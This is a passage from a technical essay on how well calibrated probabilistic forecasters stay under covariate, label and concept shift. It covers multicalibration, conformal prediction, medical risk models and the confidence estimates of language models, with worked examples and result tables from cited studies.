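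Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also give a toy example about hiring. A model gives candidates of one sex a 0.3 probability of being a good hire and candidates of the other 0.6, while the true rate is 0.5 for both. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the average gap can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the proportion of each sex the company interviews. They object that a judgement about the model should not depend on that proportion, which is reasonable for comparing two models.

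Their case for a stable measure assumes that a change in the features leaves the distribution of outcomes given the forecast unchanged. This holds for the synthetic test but not in general. In the A/B example, the outcome rate given a forecast of 0.7 falls from 0.70 to 0.54, and a measure that stayed constant there would miss a real failure. In a second experiment, they changed the brightness of 1,000 photographs by up to 50% up or down and scored two image classifiers at each level. Their measure hardly changed and consistently gave the same classifier the lower error, whereas the ranking under an older measure changed with the brightness. This stability suggests that composition effects were small in that test, but they may not be small under other shifts.

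### The 2020 experiments of Pampari and Ermon

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, gave an early demonstration of the composition effect. They drew source and target points in the plane from distributions with different spreads, and let the true rate of positives depend only on the horizontal coordinate, in the same way for both. They trained a neural network on limited source data so that its probabilities deviated from the true rates, then recalibrated it on further source data. Among points with forecasts from 0.7 to 0.8, the share of positives was between 70% and 80% in the source, as calibration requires, but nearly 100% in the target. Recalibration could leave the network worse calibrated on the target than before. Pampari and Ermon remark that a network able to learn the true relationship would have been calibrated on both.

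They then used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of ten classes of object. For each of four pairs of classes, they trained a classifier on one ratio of the two classes and tested it on another. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The recalibration fits a logistic curve to the classifier's outputs.

| Class pair | Source ratio | Target ratio | No recalibration | Recalibrated on source | Recalibrated on target |
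|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 1:4 | 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| 1 and 8 | 2:5 | 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 3 and 4 | 5:1 | 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| 6 and 9 | 2:3 | 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

For two of the pairs, recalibrating on the source data clearly increased the target error, while recalibrating on reweighted source data reduced it to about 0.04. For the pair 6 and 9, the ratio changed a great deal but the error barely rose. This is probably because the classifier separates these two classes almost perfectly, so its pools contain little variation that a shift could affect.

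Pampari and Ermon changed only the class proportions, which is label shift as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines it. The change is also a covariate shift only if each picture determines its class, so that η is always 0 or 1. This is nearly true of photographs that a person can easily identify. If many pictures were ambiguous, the experiment would also involve concept shift.

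If η is always 0 or 1, one class in the pair 2 and 7 gets weight 4 and the other 0.25. The covariance identity then predicts that a calibrated forecast of p for the class that becomes more common would come true at the rate 16p/(16p + 1 − p) in the target. A forecast of 0.5 would come true 94% of the time, an error of 0.44. The measured ECE is much lower than this, presumably because most forecasts were closer to 0 or 1, where the same weights cause smaller errors.

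### Language-model confidence in new domains

More recently, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained language models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct, using 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The models give one probability before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first for matching the share of 32 attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second for matching whether the particular answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues chose the training checkpoint using only the mathematics results, then tested it without further adjustment on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong).

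They compared this method with simplified versions of earlier ones, including one in which the model outputs a single probability before it reasons. The table gives accuracy and ECE for their method on the smaller model and for this early-confidence method on the larger one.

| Test set | Accuracy, own method (7B) | ECE, own method (7B) | Accuracy, early confidence (30B) | ECE, early confidence (30B) |
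|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.780 | 0.028 | 0.828 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 0.382 | 0.093 | 0.614 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.082 | 0.621 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.296 | 0.049 | 0.756 |

The early-confidence model is close to a base-rate forecaster. Its ECE on mathematics is very low, but the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one is 0.508, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A model that always assigned a probability of 0.805 would reproduce all four of its ECE values to within 0.001. That constant is about right for mathematics, where the model answers 83% of questions correctly, but far too high for SimpleQA, where it answers 5% correctly.

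Finlay and colleagues' own method does adjust to the domain, but not enough. The average probabilities they report for correct and incorrect answers imply that the smaller model's overall average was about 0.77 on mathematics and 0.35 on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.05. The gap between average probability and accuracy on SimpleQA accounts for nearly all of the ECE there. The larger model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025 compared with 0.022 on mathematics, but its ECE reached 0.399 on SimpleQA.

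Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ran a more controlled comparison. Their method needs no correct answers. It samples two responses to each question, checks whether they agree, and fits a rising step function from a confidence score to the rate of agreement. They tested nine models on two mathematics collections and six of them on three question-answering collections. The calibration questions came either from the same collection as the test questions or from a different collection in the same field. The table gives the average ECE, measured against correctness.

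| Score | Mathematics, same collection | Mathematics, other collection | Question answering, same collection | Question answering, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The raw token probability is the average probability the model assigned to the words it produced. It uses no calibration questions, so its error hardly changes between the two settings, which suggests that the test questions are about equally hard in both. The recalibrated versions get worse because they were fitted to a different population. In mathematics, recalibrating the token probability on the wrong collection was worse than leaving it alone, the same pattern Pampari and Ermon found.

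The learned score, which uses the model's internal state, held up better. This fits the covariance bound, since a score that distinguishes questions more finely leaves less variation in each pool, but the experiment does not test that explanation. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes across datasets, and they acknowledge that their guarantee no longer applies under shift.

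Neither study can distinguish covariate shift from other causes. The composition effect changes the relationship between the score and the outcome even when every question keeps its own true rate, but concept shift changes that relationship too. Limited overlap is also a problem. A model trained on arithmetic has seen nothing like a question about the founding date of a Colombian town, so its confidence there may be an extrapolation.

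A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times and use the share of correct attempts to estimate its true success rate on that question. No one can do this for a growth, which is either malignant or not. A study could then measure how much the success rate varies among questions with the same stated confidence, and how the mix of success rates changes between collections. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) takes a step in this direction by comparing error rates across subgroups of answers with the same confidence score, which gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Neither 2026 study reports such a breakdown for its shifted test sets.

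## Calibration within groups of questions

Conditional calibration protects a forecaster against every covariate shift with overlap, so a tester would like to confirm it before anyone relies on the forecaster's answers to unresolvable questions. Scores on resolvable questions cannot confirm it when the records are detailed. Suppose a record consists of 20 yes-or-no features, which allows about a million different records. If all of them are equally common, 10,000 resolvable questions cover fewer than 1% of them, and about 99% of those questions have a record that no other question in the sample shares. The tester therefore has at most one outcome for almost every record. Calibration within groups of questions is a weaker requirement that a tester can check.

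### Why outcomes cannot certify the true rates

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies procedures that use a set of answered questions to compute an interval for η(x), the true rate for a new question with features x. The interval must contain η(x) at least, say, 90% of the time, however the outcomes depend on the features. Barber proves that if no single feature value has positive probability, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

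If no feature value comes up twice, the answered questions look the same in two different worlds. In the first, every question has a true rate of 0.5. In the second, each feature value has a true rate of 0 or 1, set in advance by a coin toss. The true rate in the second world equals the outcome, so a valid interval must contain the outcome 90% of the time. Because the procedure gets the same kind of data in both worlds, its intervals must also contain the outcome 90% of the time in the first, where the true rate is 0.5.

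Barber turns this into a lower bound on the average length of the interval. If the true rate is 0.5 everywhere, a valid 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.9. A procedure that ignores the data can achieve this minimum by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. If the true rate is 0.1 everywhere, the minimum is 0.5. The bound does not depend on the number of answered questions, so collecting more of them does not lower it. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

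A tester can avoid the bound by assuming that similar records have similar true rates and estimating each rate from its neighbours. But the number of answered questions this requires grows quickly with the number of features in a record. Barber cites a standard result that, if the true rate cannot change faster than some fixed slope, the best achievable error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of answered questions and d the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as many questions with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten. The tester also cannot verify the assumption from the answered questions, because the two worlds above differ in exactly this respect and produce the same data.

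The problem also affects methods for repairing marginal calibration. Many of them fit a strictly increasing curve from raw forecasts to outcomes, as the logistic recalibration in Pampari and Ermon's experiments did. Gupta and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee calibration for every forecaster and every distribution, even with unlimited data. A strictly increasing curve never maps two different forecasts to the same value, so forecasts that rarely repeated before the repair still rarely repeat afterwards. Sorting forecasts into a fixed number of bins and replacing each forecast with its bin's observed rate does provide such a guarantee.

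### Checking many groups at once

The same reasoning works for any fixed list of groups, whether or not the forecast defines them. Suppose a group contains N answered questions whose outcomes have variance V. Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − a, the observed rates in all B groups lie within

√(2V ln(3B/a) / N) + 3 ln(3B/a) / N

of the true group rates. With ten groups, 1,000 questions in each, rates near 0.5 and a = 0.1, the margin is about 0.07. With 1,000 groups of the same size it is about 0.10. The number of groups enters only through a logarithm, so checking a hundred times as many groups adds little to the margin. Gupta and colleagues state the result for groups that do not overlap, but the argument bounds each group separately, so it also covers overlapping groups. One question can then count towards many groups, which keeps the total number of questions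 manageable.

### Multicalibration

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proposed calibration within each of several separate groups as a fairness condition, as Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) recount in *HappyMap*. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum extended the idea in 2018 to large collections of overlapping groups and named it multicalibration. In the form that Deng and colleagues use, a forecaster f is multicalibrated for a collection C of functions, with tolerance α, if

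|E[c(f(X), X) · (f(X) − Y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Each function c assigns a weight to a question based on its features and its forecast. If c is 1 for questions in a group G that receive the forecast p, and 0 for all others, the condition becomes

P(X in G, f(X) = p) · |p − E[Y | f(X) = p, X in G]| ≤ α.

A tolerance of zero means marginal calibration if C contains only the functions that pick out a single forecast value, and conditional calibration if C contains every bounded function of the features.

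The tolerance applies to the gap multiplied by the group's share of the questions, so small groups get weak protection. At α = 0.01, if a group makes up 5% of the questions and shares one forecast, its rate can differ from that forecast by up to 0.2. If it makes up 1%, the condition does not constrain it at all.

The algorithm that produces a multicalibrated forecaster starts with any forecaster, even a constant one, and searches the collection for a function c with E[c · (f − Y)] > α. If it finds one, it subtracts a small multiple of c from the forecasts, raises any result below 0 to 0, lowers any above 1 to 1, and searches again. It stops when it finds no such function. The collection includes the negative of each function, so the search also finds forecasts that are too low.

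In the A/B example, the forecaster gives 0.7 to two equally common types with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5. For type A the violation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With α = 0.01 and steps of 0.01, the algorithm raises the forecast for A to 0.88 in 18 steps, which reduces the violation to 0.01. It lowers the forecast for B to 0.52, also in 18 steps. Larger steps would reach the same region sooner.

The loop always ends, because each correction reduces the average squared error. If every c lies between −1 and 1 and the step size is α, one correction reduces that error by

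2α · E[c · (f − Y)] − α² · E[c²] > 2α² − α² = α².

Moving forecasts back into the range 0 to 1 cannot increase their squared error, because the outcomes lie in that range. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are fewer than 1/α² corrections, which means fewer than 10,000 for α = 0.01.

The hard part is finding the violation. A computer can check a short list of groups one at a time, but searching a large or infinite collection requires a learning algorithm. Deng and colleagues note that this search is at least as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule in a class when none fits perfectly.

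Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyse a practical version. It sorts the questions into buckets by forecast and, in each bucket, fits a simple model called an auditor, such as a small decision tree, to predict the forecaster's remaining errors from the features. It then uses a validation set to find the bucket with the worst violation, corrects the forecasts there, and repeats this until the worst violation falls below a threshold. Ye and Li prove that, given enough data, the procedure ends after a number of steps of order 1/α² and produces an approximately multicalibrated forecaster. Their proof assumes that the auditor always finds a correction at least some fixed fraction as good as the best one available. They also show that the guarantee extends from the auditor's own functions to sums of them. Sums of small trees can approximate a very wide range of functions, whereas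 sums of indicators for a fixed list of groups add nothing new.

### Why the right collection protects against a shift

Suppose that the collection contains, for each forecast value p, the function that equals the weight ratio w(x) when f(x) = p and 0 otherwise. Let s_u(p) be the share of unresolvable questions that receive p. Under covariate shift with overlap, an average over unresolvable questions equals an average over resolvable ones weighted by w. Therefore

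s_u(p) · (p − E_u[Y | f(X) = p]) = E_r[w(X) · 1{f(X) = p} · (f(X) − Y)],

where 1{f(X) = p} is 1 if the forecast is p and 0 otherwise. Multicalibration keeps the right-hand side between −α and α, so the calibration error at p among the unresolvable questions is at most α/s_u(p). With α = 0 the forecaster is exactly marginally calibrated there. If it is also marginally calibrated on the resolvable questions, the covariance between weight ratio and true rate is zero in every pool. With ten forecast values, the expected calibration error after the shift is at most 10α.

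If the collection contains only w, without the split by forecast value, the same calculation gives just calibration in the large, meaning that the average forecast among unresolvable questions is within α of their share of yes answers.

A collection usually contains group indicators and other bounded functions rather than the weight ratio itself. Ye and Li show that any non-negative function h in the collection covers the shift with weight ratio w = h/E[h], with an average error of at most α/E[h]. If h indicates a group that contains 5% of resolvable questions and all unresolvable ones, the bound is 20α, so even a tolerance of α = 0.01 allows an average error of 0.2. More extreme shifts require a smaller tolerance, which takes more data to achieve.

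### Universal adaptability and reweighting

The standard way to handle a known covariate shift is to reweight. Gupta and colleagues estimate the rate of a bin in the new population by

Σ w(x_i) y_i / Σ w(x_i),

where the sums run over the resolvable questions in the bin. For the 10/90 mix of A and B, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8 and the estimate is 0.54, which is correct. Their error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which is 81 here, so large shifts need far more data.

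In practice, w usually comes from propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a case with features x belongs to the new population rather than the old one, and w is proportional to the score divided by one minus the score. Estimating the score requires a sample of features from the new population, and each new population needs its own estimate. The forecast of 0.54 is also right only for this mix of A and B. If they become equally common again, it is 0.16 too low.

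In 2022, Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative they called universal adaptability. *Multi-CATE* (2024) summarises the idea as a single forecaster, built from the old population without knowing which shift will occur, whose estimate of the average outcome has only a small bias in any later population within a broad class of shifts. Kim and colleagues showed that multicalibration can achieve this, as can the weaker condition in which the functions c depend only on the features.

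Ye and Li prove a more general version. Let w* be the ratio in the collection that is closest to the true ratio w. On the new population, the difference between the forecaster's average forecast and the share of yes answers is at most the sum of three terms: the error of a reweighting estimator that uses w*, a constant times the distance between w and w*, and a term proportional to α. So a multicalibrated forecaster with no data from the new population does nearly as well, in the worst case, as an analyst who reweights with the best ratio in the collection.

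Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US national health surveys, NHANES and NHIS. Ye and Li report that multicalibrated forecasters matched and often outperformed propensity-score reweighting on these surveys and in their own earlier work on survival data, both overall and within subgroups. These results concern average outcomes in a population, so they do not show that each individual forecast value stayed calibrated. The second part of Ye and Li's theorem covers calibration at individual forecast values. If the collection contains the products of the weight ratios and a second set of functions, such as the indicators of each forecast value, the forecaster remains multicalibrated for the second set after the shift. The tolerance increases by a constant times the distance from w to the nearest ratio in the collection.

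Not needing a target sample is an advantage when questions are unresolvable. A clinic could list the growths it left in place and estimate their weights, but the builder of a general forecaster cannot list in advance all the unresolvable questions people will ask it.

### A shift inside a group

The protection depends on which groups are in the collection. Suppose type B consists of two equally common subtypes, with true rates of 0.3 and 0.7, which average to 0.5. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B is calibrated within both groups, and it stays calibrated if the proportions of A and B change. But if the mix inside B moves to 80% of the first subtype and 20% of the second, the share of yes answers in B becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and the forecast of 0.5 is no longer calibrated.

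The table compares three forecasters by expected calibration error (lower is better). In the first shift, group A falls from 50% to 10% of the questions, and the mix inside group B stays at 50/50. In the second, A stays at 50% of the questions, and the mix inside B changes to 80/20.

| Forecaster | Resolvable questions | A falls to 10% | Mix inside B moves to 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all questions | 0 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
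| 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 for A, 0.3 and 0.7 for the subtypes of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second shift, the forecaster that separates A from B does no better than the one that gives every question the same number. The weight ratio is 1.6 for the first subtype and 0.4 for the second, but every combination of the indicators for A and B is constant inside B. Adding the subtypes to the collection would fix this problem, but each subtype might have subtypes of its own. A tester who stops at any level is protected against shifts between the groups at that level but not within them.

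Ye and Li's simulations show how much the choice of collection matters. They generated numerical outcomes from five continuous features and two binary ones representing gender and ethnicity. They then used different auditors to correct a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and measured the average error in subgroups with curved boundaries and under weighted shifts, none of which they had specified to the auditors. Auditors that could only add a constant or a linear correction helped little, while tree auditors reduced the bias and squared error much more. Dividing the forecasts into more buckets made little difference.

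When Ye and Li hid the two binary features from both the model and the auditor, none of the auditors, including the trees, noticeably reduced the bias between the groups. An auditor cannot correct a difference between questions whose recorded features are identical. Multicalibration therefore offers no protection when unrecorded information affects which questions get answered. Researchers have also extended multicalibration to weights that depend on the outcome, to handle shifts that change the true rates.

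A richer collection also increases the risk of overfitting. With exact averages, each correction reduces the squared error, but with finite data the corrections start to fit noise. In the simulations, finer divisions into groups and buckets improved calibration but could slightly increase the overall error, and running the procedure for too long made the forecasts worse. Ye and Li recommend building the collection around the shifts that people expect, and using tree auditors when they know little about the shift. This is sensible advice, but the simulated shifts depended on only two of the seven features, both available to the auditors, and the relation between features and outcomes stayed fixed.

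### The same pattern in prediction sets

Conformal prediction sets can also meet their stated coverage rate on average but fall below it for a whole group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose prediction intervals are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25. This can happen if 5% of patients are under 25 and the intervals are always right for everyone else. At a clinic where half the patients are under 25, the same intervals would have 50% coverage. Reweighting can restore average coverage when the weight ratio is known, as in an earlier method cited by Gupta and colleagues. If coverage is 95% at every feature value, reweighting is unnecessary because any mix of feature values also has 95% coverage.

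Conditional coverage is as hard to guarantee as conditional calibration. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method that guarantees it for numerical outcomes must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every feature value that individually has zero probability. Barber and colleagues relax the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the population. They prove that no method can do essentially better than requiring 99.5% coverage on average, a crude solution that makes the intervals much wider.

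Useful guarantees are possible when the collection of groups is limited, as with multicalibration. Barber and colleagues measure the size of a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. If this is small compared with n, the number of answered questions, a modified conformal method gives valid intervals close to the best of their type. For a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, they show that a collection becomes too rich once its groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every way. If the groups are all the balls in a space of d continuous features, that happens when d is at least 2n + 1. With 1,000 answered questions, a collection as simple as "all patients similar to this one" is therefore too rich if the record has 2,001 features.

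## Concept shift: when the outcome given the features changes

The protection described so far, from conditional calibration to multicalibration, requires each kind of question to have the same true rate whether or not it can be resolved. Under concept shift these rates differ, so a forecaster that is right about every kind of resolvable question can still be wrong about all the unresolvable kinds.

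### The two parts of the error

Take a forecaster that is marginally calibrated on the resolvable questions, and keep the overlap premise. Both the mix of questions and the true rates may now differ between the populations. If each kind of question had kept its old rate, the share of yes answers among unresolvable questions with forecast p would be Σ u(x) η_r(x) / Σ u(x). Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

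E_u[Y | f(X) = p] − p = Cov_p(w, η_r) / E_p[w] + E_u[η_u(X) − η_r(X) | f(X) = p].

The first term is the error from covariate shift, and the second is the average change in the true rate over the unresolvable questions with that forecast.

In the A/B example, the forecaster gives 0.7 to both types, and type B rises from 50% to 90% of the questions. If B's true rate also falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of yes answers is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, so the error is −0.25. The change in mix contributes −0.16, and the change in B's rate contributes 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09.

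For a conditionally calibrated forecaster, η_r(x) equals p throughout the pool, so the covariance and the first term are both zero. The second term remains, and at each feature value the forecast is off by exactly η_u(x) − η_r(x).

Conditional calibration does not even guarantee the smaller calibration error, because the two terms can have opposite signs. If B's rate had risen to about 0.68 instead, the terms would cancel and the forecaster that gives 0.7 to everything would still be calibrated, while a forecaster that states 0.5 for B would be about 0.18 too low there. This is no reason to prefer the cruder forecaster, since nobody could know in advance that the terms would cancel.

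Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a model's average loss in the same way, first changing the mix of features and then the outcomes given the features. They warn that a small average change can hide a large one in a subgroup, and test for subgroups in which either part is large. The second term above can also hide changes. If every question in a pool is forecast at 0.5, and the true probability rises to 0.8 for half of them and falls to 0.2 for the rest, the pool stays calibrated but every forecast is off by 0.3.

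A tester can estimate the first term from the outcomes of resolvable questions and the features of unresolvable ones, but estimating the second requires the outcomes of the unresolvable questions.

### Changed mechanisms, and features that are effects

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists changes in measurement error, in people's behaviour and in unrecorded factors as possible causes of concept shift. For example, if the clinic's laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for the blood marker, "marker raised" will include milder cases, and the malignancy rate among growths with a raised marker will probably fall.

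Concept shift can also happen when every mechanism stays the same, if the features are effects of the outcome. Label shift is an example, as in the pandemic described earlier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. They suspect that the real rate is even higher, because the classifier learned when pneumonia was rare and so underestimates its probability in uncertain cases.

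In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguished between predicting an effect from its causes and predicting a cause from its effects. Lipton and colleagues associate covariate shift with the first and label shift with the second.

### The same test result in a screening clinic and a hospital

A simulation by van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, contains a simple example. A patient has a disease (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), and a test gives a number x drawn from a normal distribution with mean Y and variance 1. Let π be the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. The density of x among sick patients divided by its density among healthy ones is e^(x − 1/2), so Bayes' theorem gives

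η(x) = π e^(x − 1/2) / (π e^(x − 1/2) + 1 − π).

A result of x = 0.5 is halfway between the two means, so sick and healthy patients are equally likely to produce it. It is therefore no evidence either way, and η(0.5) = π. The right forecast is 0.2 in a screening clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and 0.5 in a hospital where half do. The table gives the true rate for several results in the three settings of the simulation.

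| Test result x | Screening clinic (π = 0.2) | General practice (π = 1/3) | Hospital (π = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

A forecaster that uses the probabilities in the screening column is conditionally calibrated in the screening clinic, but its forecasts are too low for every patient in the hospital. Its average forecast in the hospital is about 0.25, although half of the patients there are ill. The forecasts are too low even though every test result occurs in both places and the test works identically in both.

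### Correcting for a new prevalence

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). In odds form, Bayes' theorem says that the odds of disease given x equal the odds of the prevalence times the density ratio at x. Under label shift the density ratio is the same in both populations, so only the prevalence changes the result:

log-odds of η_u(x) = log-odds of η_r(x) + log-odds of π_u − log-odds of π_r.

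Moving from the screening clinic to the hospital adds 1.39 to every log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4. Probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40 become 0.50 and 0.73, as in the table. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) uses the equivalent rule for any number of classes. The rule multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

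If the prevalence is known, the correction needs only marginal calibration. The forecast is a function of the features, so under label shift its distribution within each class also stays the same, and Bayes' theorem can be applied to the forecast instead of the features. Suppose 50% of the growths that surgeons remove are malignant, compared with 20% of those they leave, and the features have the same distribution within each class in both groups. The scan-only forecaster's 0.75 and 0.25 should then be corrected to 0.43 and 0.08, which are marginally calibrated on the growths left in place. Conditional calibration gives no advantage here, since both kinds of forecaster are wrong without the correction.

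The new prevalence is often unknown, but we can estimate it from unlabelled cases. Lipton and colleagues rely on a classifier's error rates within each class staying the same under label shift. Suppose the classifier flags every patient with x above 0.5. It then flags 69% of sick patients and 31% of healthy ones in any setting. If it flags 50% of patients in a new hospital, the prevalence must be (0.50 − 0.31)/(0.69 − 0.31) = 0.5. The method works even if the classifier is uncalibrated, but the classifier must flag sick and healthy patients at different rates, and the old data must include both classes.

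*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an older method by Saerens and colleagues. The method starts from the old prevalence, corrects every forecast, takes the average corrected forecast as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. It does need calibrated forecasts. Garg and colleagues also give a condition under which the new prevalence can be identified. For yes/no questions, the forecasts must be distributed differently in the two classes. The base-rate forecaster fails this condition because it gives everyone the same number.

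Applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift makes correct forecasts wrong. Suppose a general practice refers every patient with x above 0.5 to a hospital that sees no other patients. The prevalence is then 53% in the hospital, compared with 33% in the practice. Because referral depended only on x, the chance of disease at each x is unchanged, so this is covariate shift, even though x is an effect of the disease. For a patient just above the threshold, the right forecast is still about 0.33, but the correction would raise it to 0.53. The kind of shift therefore depends on how patients reached the new population as well as on the direction of causation.

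### Prognosis and diagnosis models in medicine

van Amsterdam applies the causal distinction to medical risk models. Prognosis usually predicts a future outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. Diagnosis usually predicts a present cause from its effects. The study defines a shift in case-mix as a change in the distribution of the cause alone, so the features shift in prognosis and the prevalence shifts in diagnosis. The prediction is that calibration will be stable and discrimination will vary for prognostic models, and the reverse for diagnostic ones. When a third factor causes both the features and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, neither is stable.

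The first theorem is the earlier result that conditional calibration survives covariate shift, given overlap. Miscalibration here is the gap between the forecast and the true rate at each x. The second theorem covers label shift, which leaves the distribution of forecasts within each class unchanged. Sensitivity (the share of sick patients with forecasts above a threshold) and specificity (the share of healthy patients with forecasts at or below it) therefore stay the same at every threshold. So does the AUC, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher forecast than a random healthy one.

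The paper formally defines calibration as marginal calibration, but its first theorem assumes and proves conditional calibration. The April 2025 revision states the overlap condition more carefully but keeps this mismatch. Combining the definition with the theorem would wrongly imply that the scan-only forecaster stays calibrated when the mix of growths changes. As shown earlier, the share of malignant growths among those it puts at 0.75 can fall to 60%. The main text does warn that a model's average calibration will generally change if its miscalibration depends on the features.

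The simulation compares a prognostic and a diagnostic model in three settings: screening, general practice and hospital. For diagnosis, it uses the test described above. For prognosis, it draws each patient's risk from a distribution that depends on the setting, and the single feature is the log-odds of that risk. The listed parameters give an average risk of 0.09 in screening and one third in both general practice and hospital. The paper describes the hospital as having the highest prevalence, but its risks differ from those in general practice only in being more tightly clustered.

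Van Amsterdam trained each type of model in each of three settings and tested it in all three, giving six models with three results each. The prognostic models kept the same calibration while their AUC changed, and the diagnostic models kept the same AUC while their calibration changed. These results illustrate the theorems but cannot show a difference between marginal and conditional calibration, because the two coincide when no two feature values get the same forecast. That is the case here, since each model has one feature and a forecast that rises with it.

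The empirical part uses a published review of 1,382 prediction models for cardiovascular disease, with 2,030 validations on new patients. Van Amsterdam kept the 1,170 validations, covering 342 models, that reported an AUC for both the original and the new patients and whose model type was known. As predicted, the AUC varied more for prognostic models, with a variance ratio of 8.2 (interval 3.41 to 15.10).

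That ratio rests on only 16 diagnostic validations out of 1,170, covering 11 models. The review also has no quantitative data on calibration, so the study could not test the part of the theory that matters most here, that prognostic models have more stable calibration. Van Amsterdam acknowledges both limits and adds that equating diagnosis with predicting causes may be too crude. Many diagnostic models include age, which is a cause of disease, and reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

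The paper's advice for reading validation studies is more useful than this evidence might suggest. If calibration and discrimination are both stable between two hospitals, the hospitals' patients probably did not differ much, so the comparison is weak evidence of robustness. The evidence is stronger if only one of the two measures changes.

### Learning from several labelled populations

Outcomes from several populations, such as different hospitals, can show which forecasts may not hold in a new population. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients who all receive a forecast of 0.9. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may rely on evidence whose meaning depends on the hospital. They require marginal calibration separately in each training population, or domain. They prove that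 such a forecaster is invariant, meaning that the share of yes answers at each forecast is the same in all those domains. Conversely, relabelling the outputs of any invariant forecaster can make it calibrated in all of them.

Suppose there are two clues to the answer. The first is right 75% of the time in every domain. The second is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. If the two domains are the same size, a forecaster that relies on the second clue and states 0.85 is calibrated on the pooled data but not in either domain. A forecaster that relies on the first clue and states 0.75 is calibrated in both, and stays calibrated in a third domain where the second clue is usually wrong. In a similar test case, Wald and colleagues show that the only forecasters calibrated in both training domains are the one that uses the stable clue alone and the uninformative one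 that always states the same probability.

Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If the number of training domains is more than twice the number of unstable features, and the domains are sufficiently varied, a classifier calibrated in all of them gives the unstable features no weight and is therefore calibrated in every domain of the same family. With 100 unstable features, this requires more than 200 labelled domains. The proof assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe it as motivation for their methods more than a full justification.

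In their experiments, they penalised miscalibration in each training domain. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, a classifier with standard training improved its accuracy in detecting tumours from 66.7% to 75.8%. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. These large gains in accuracy do not show that the forecasts were calibrated in the new domains.

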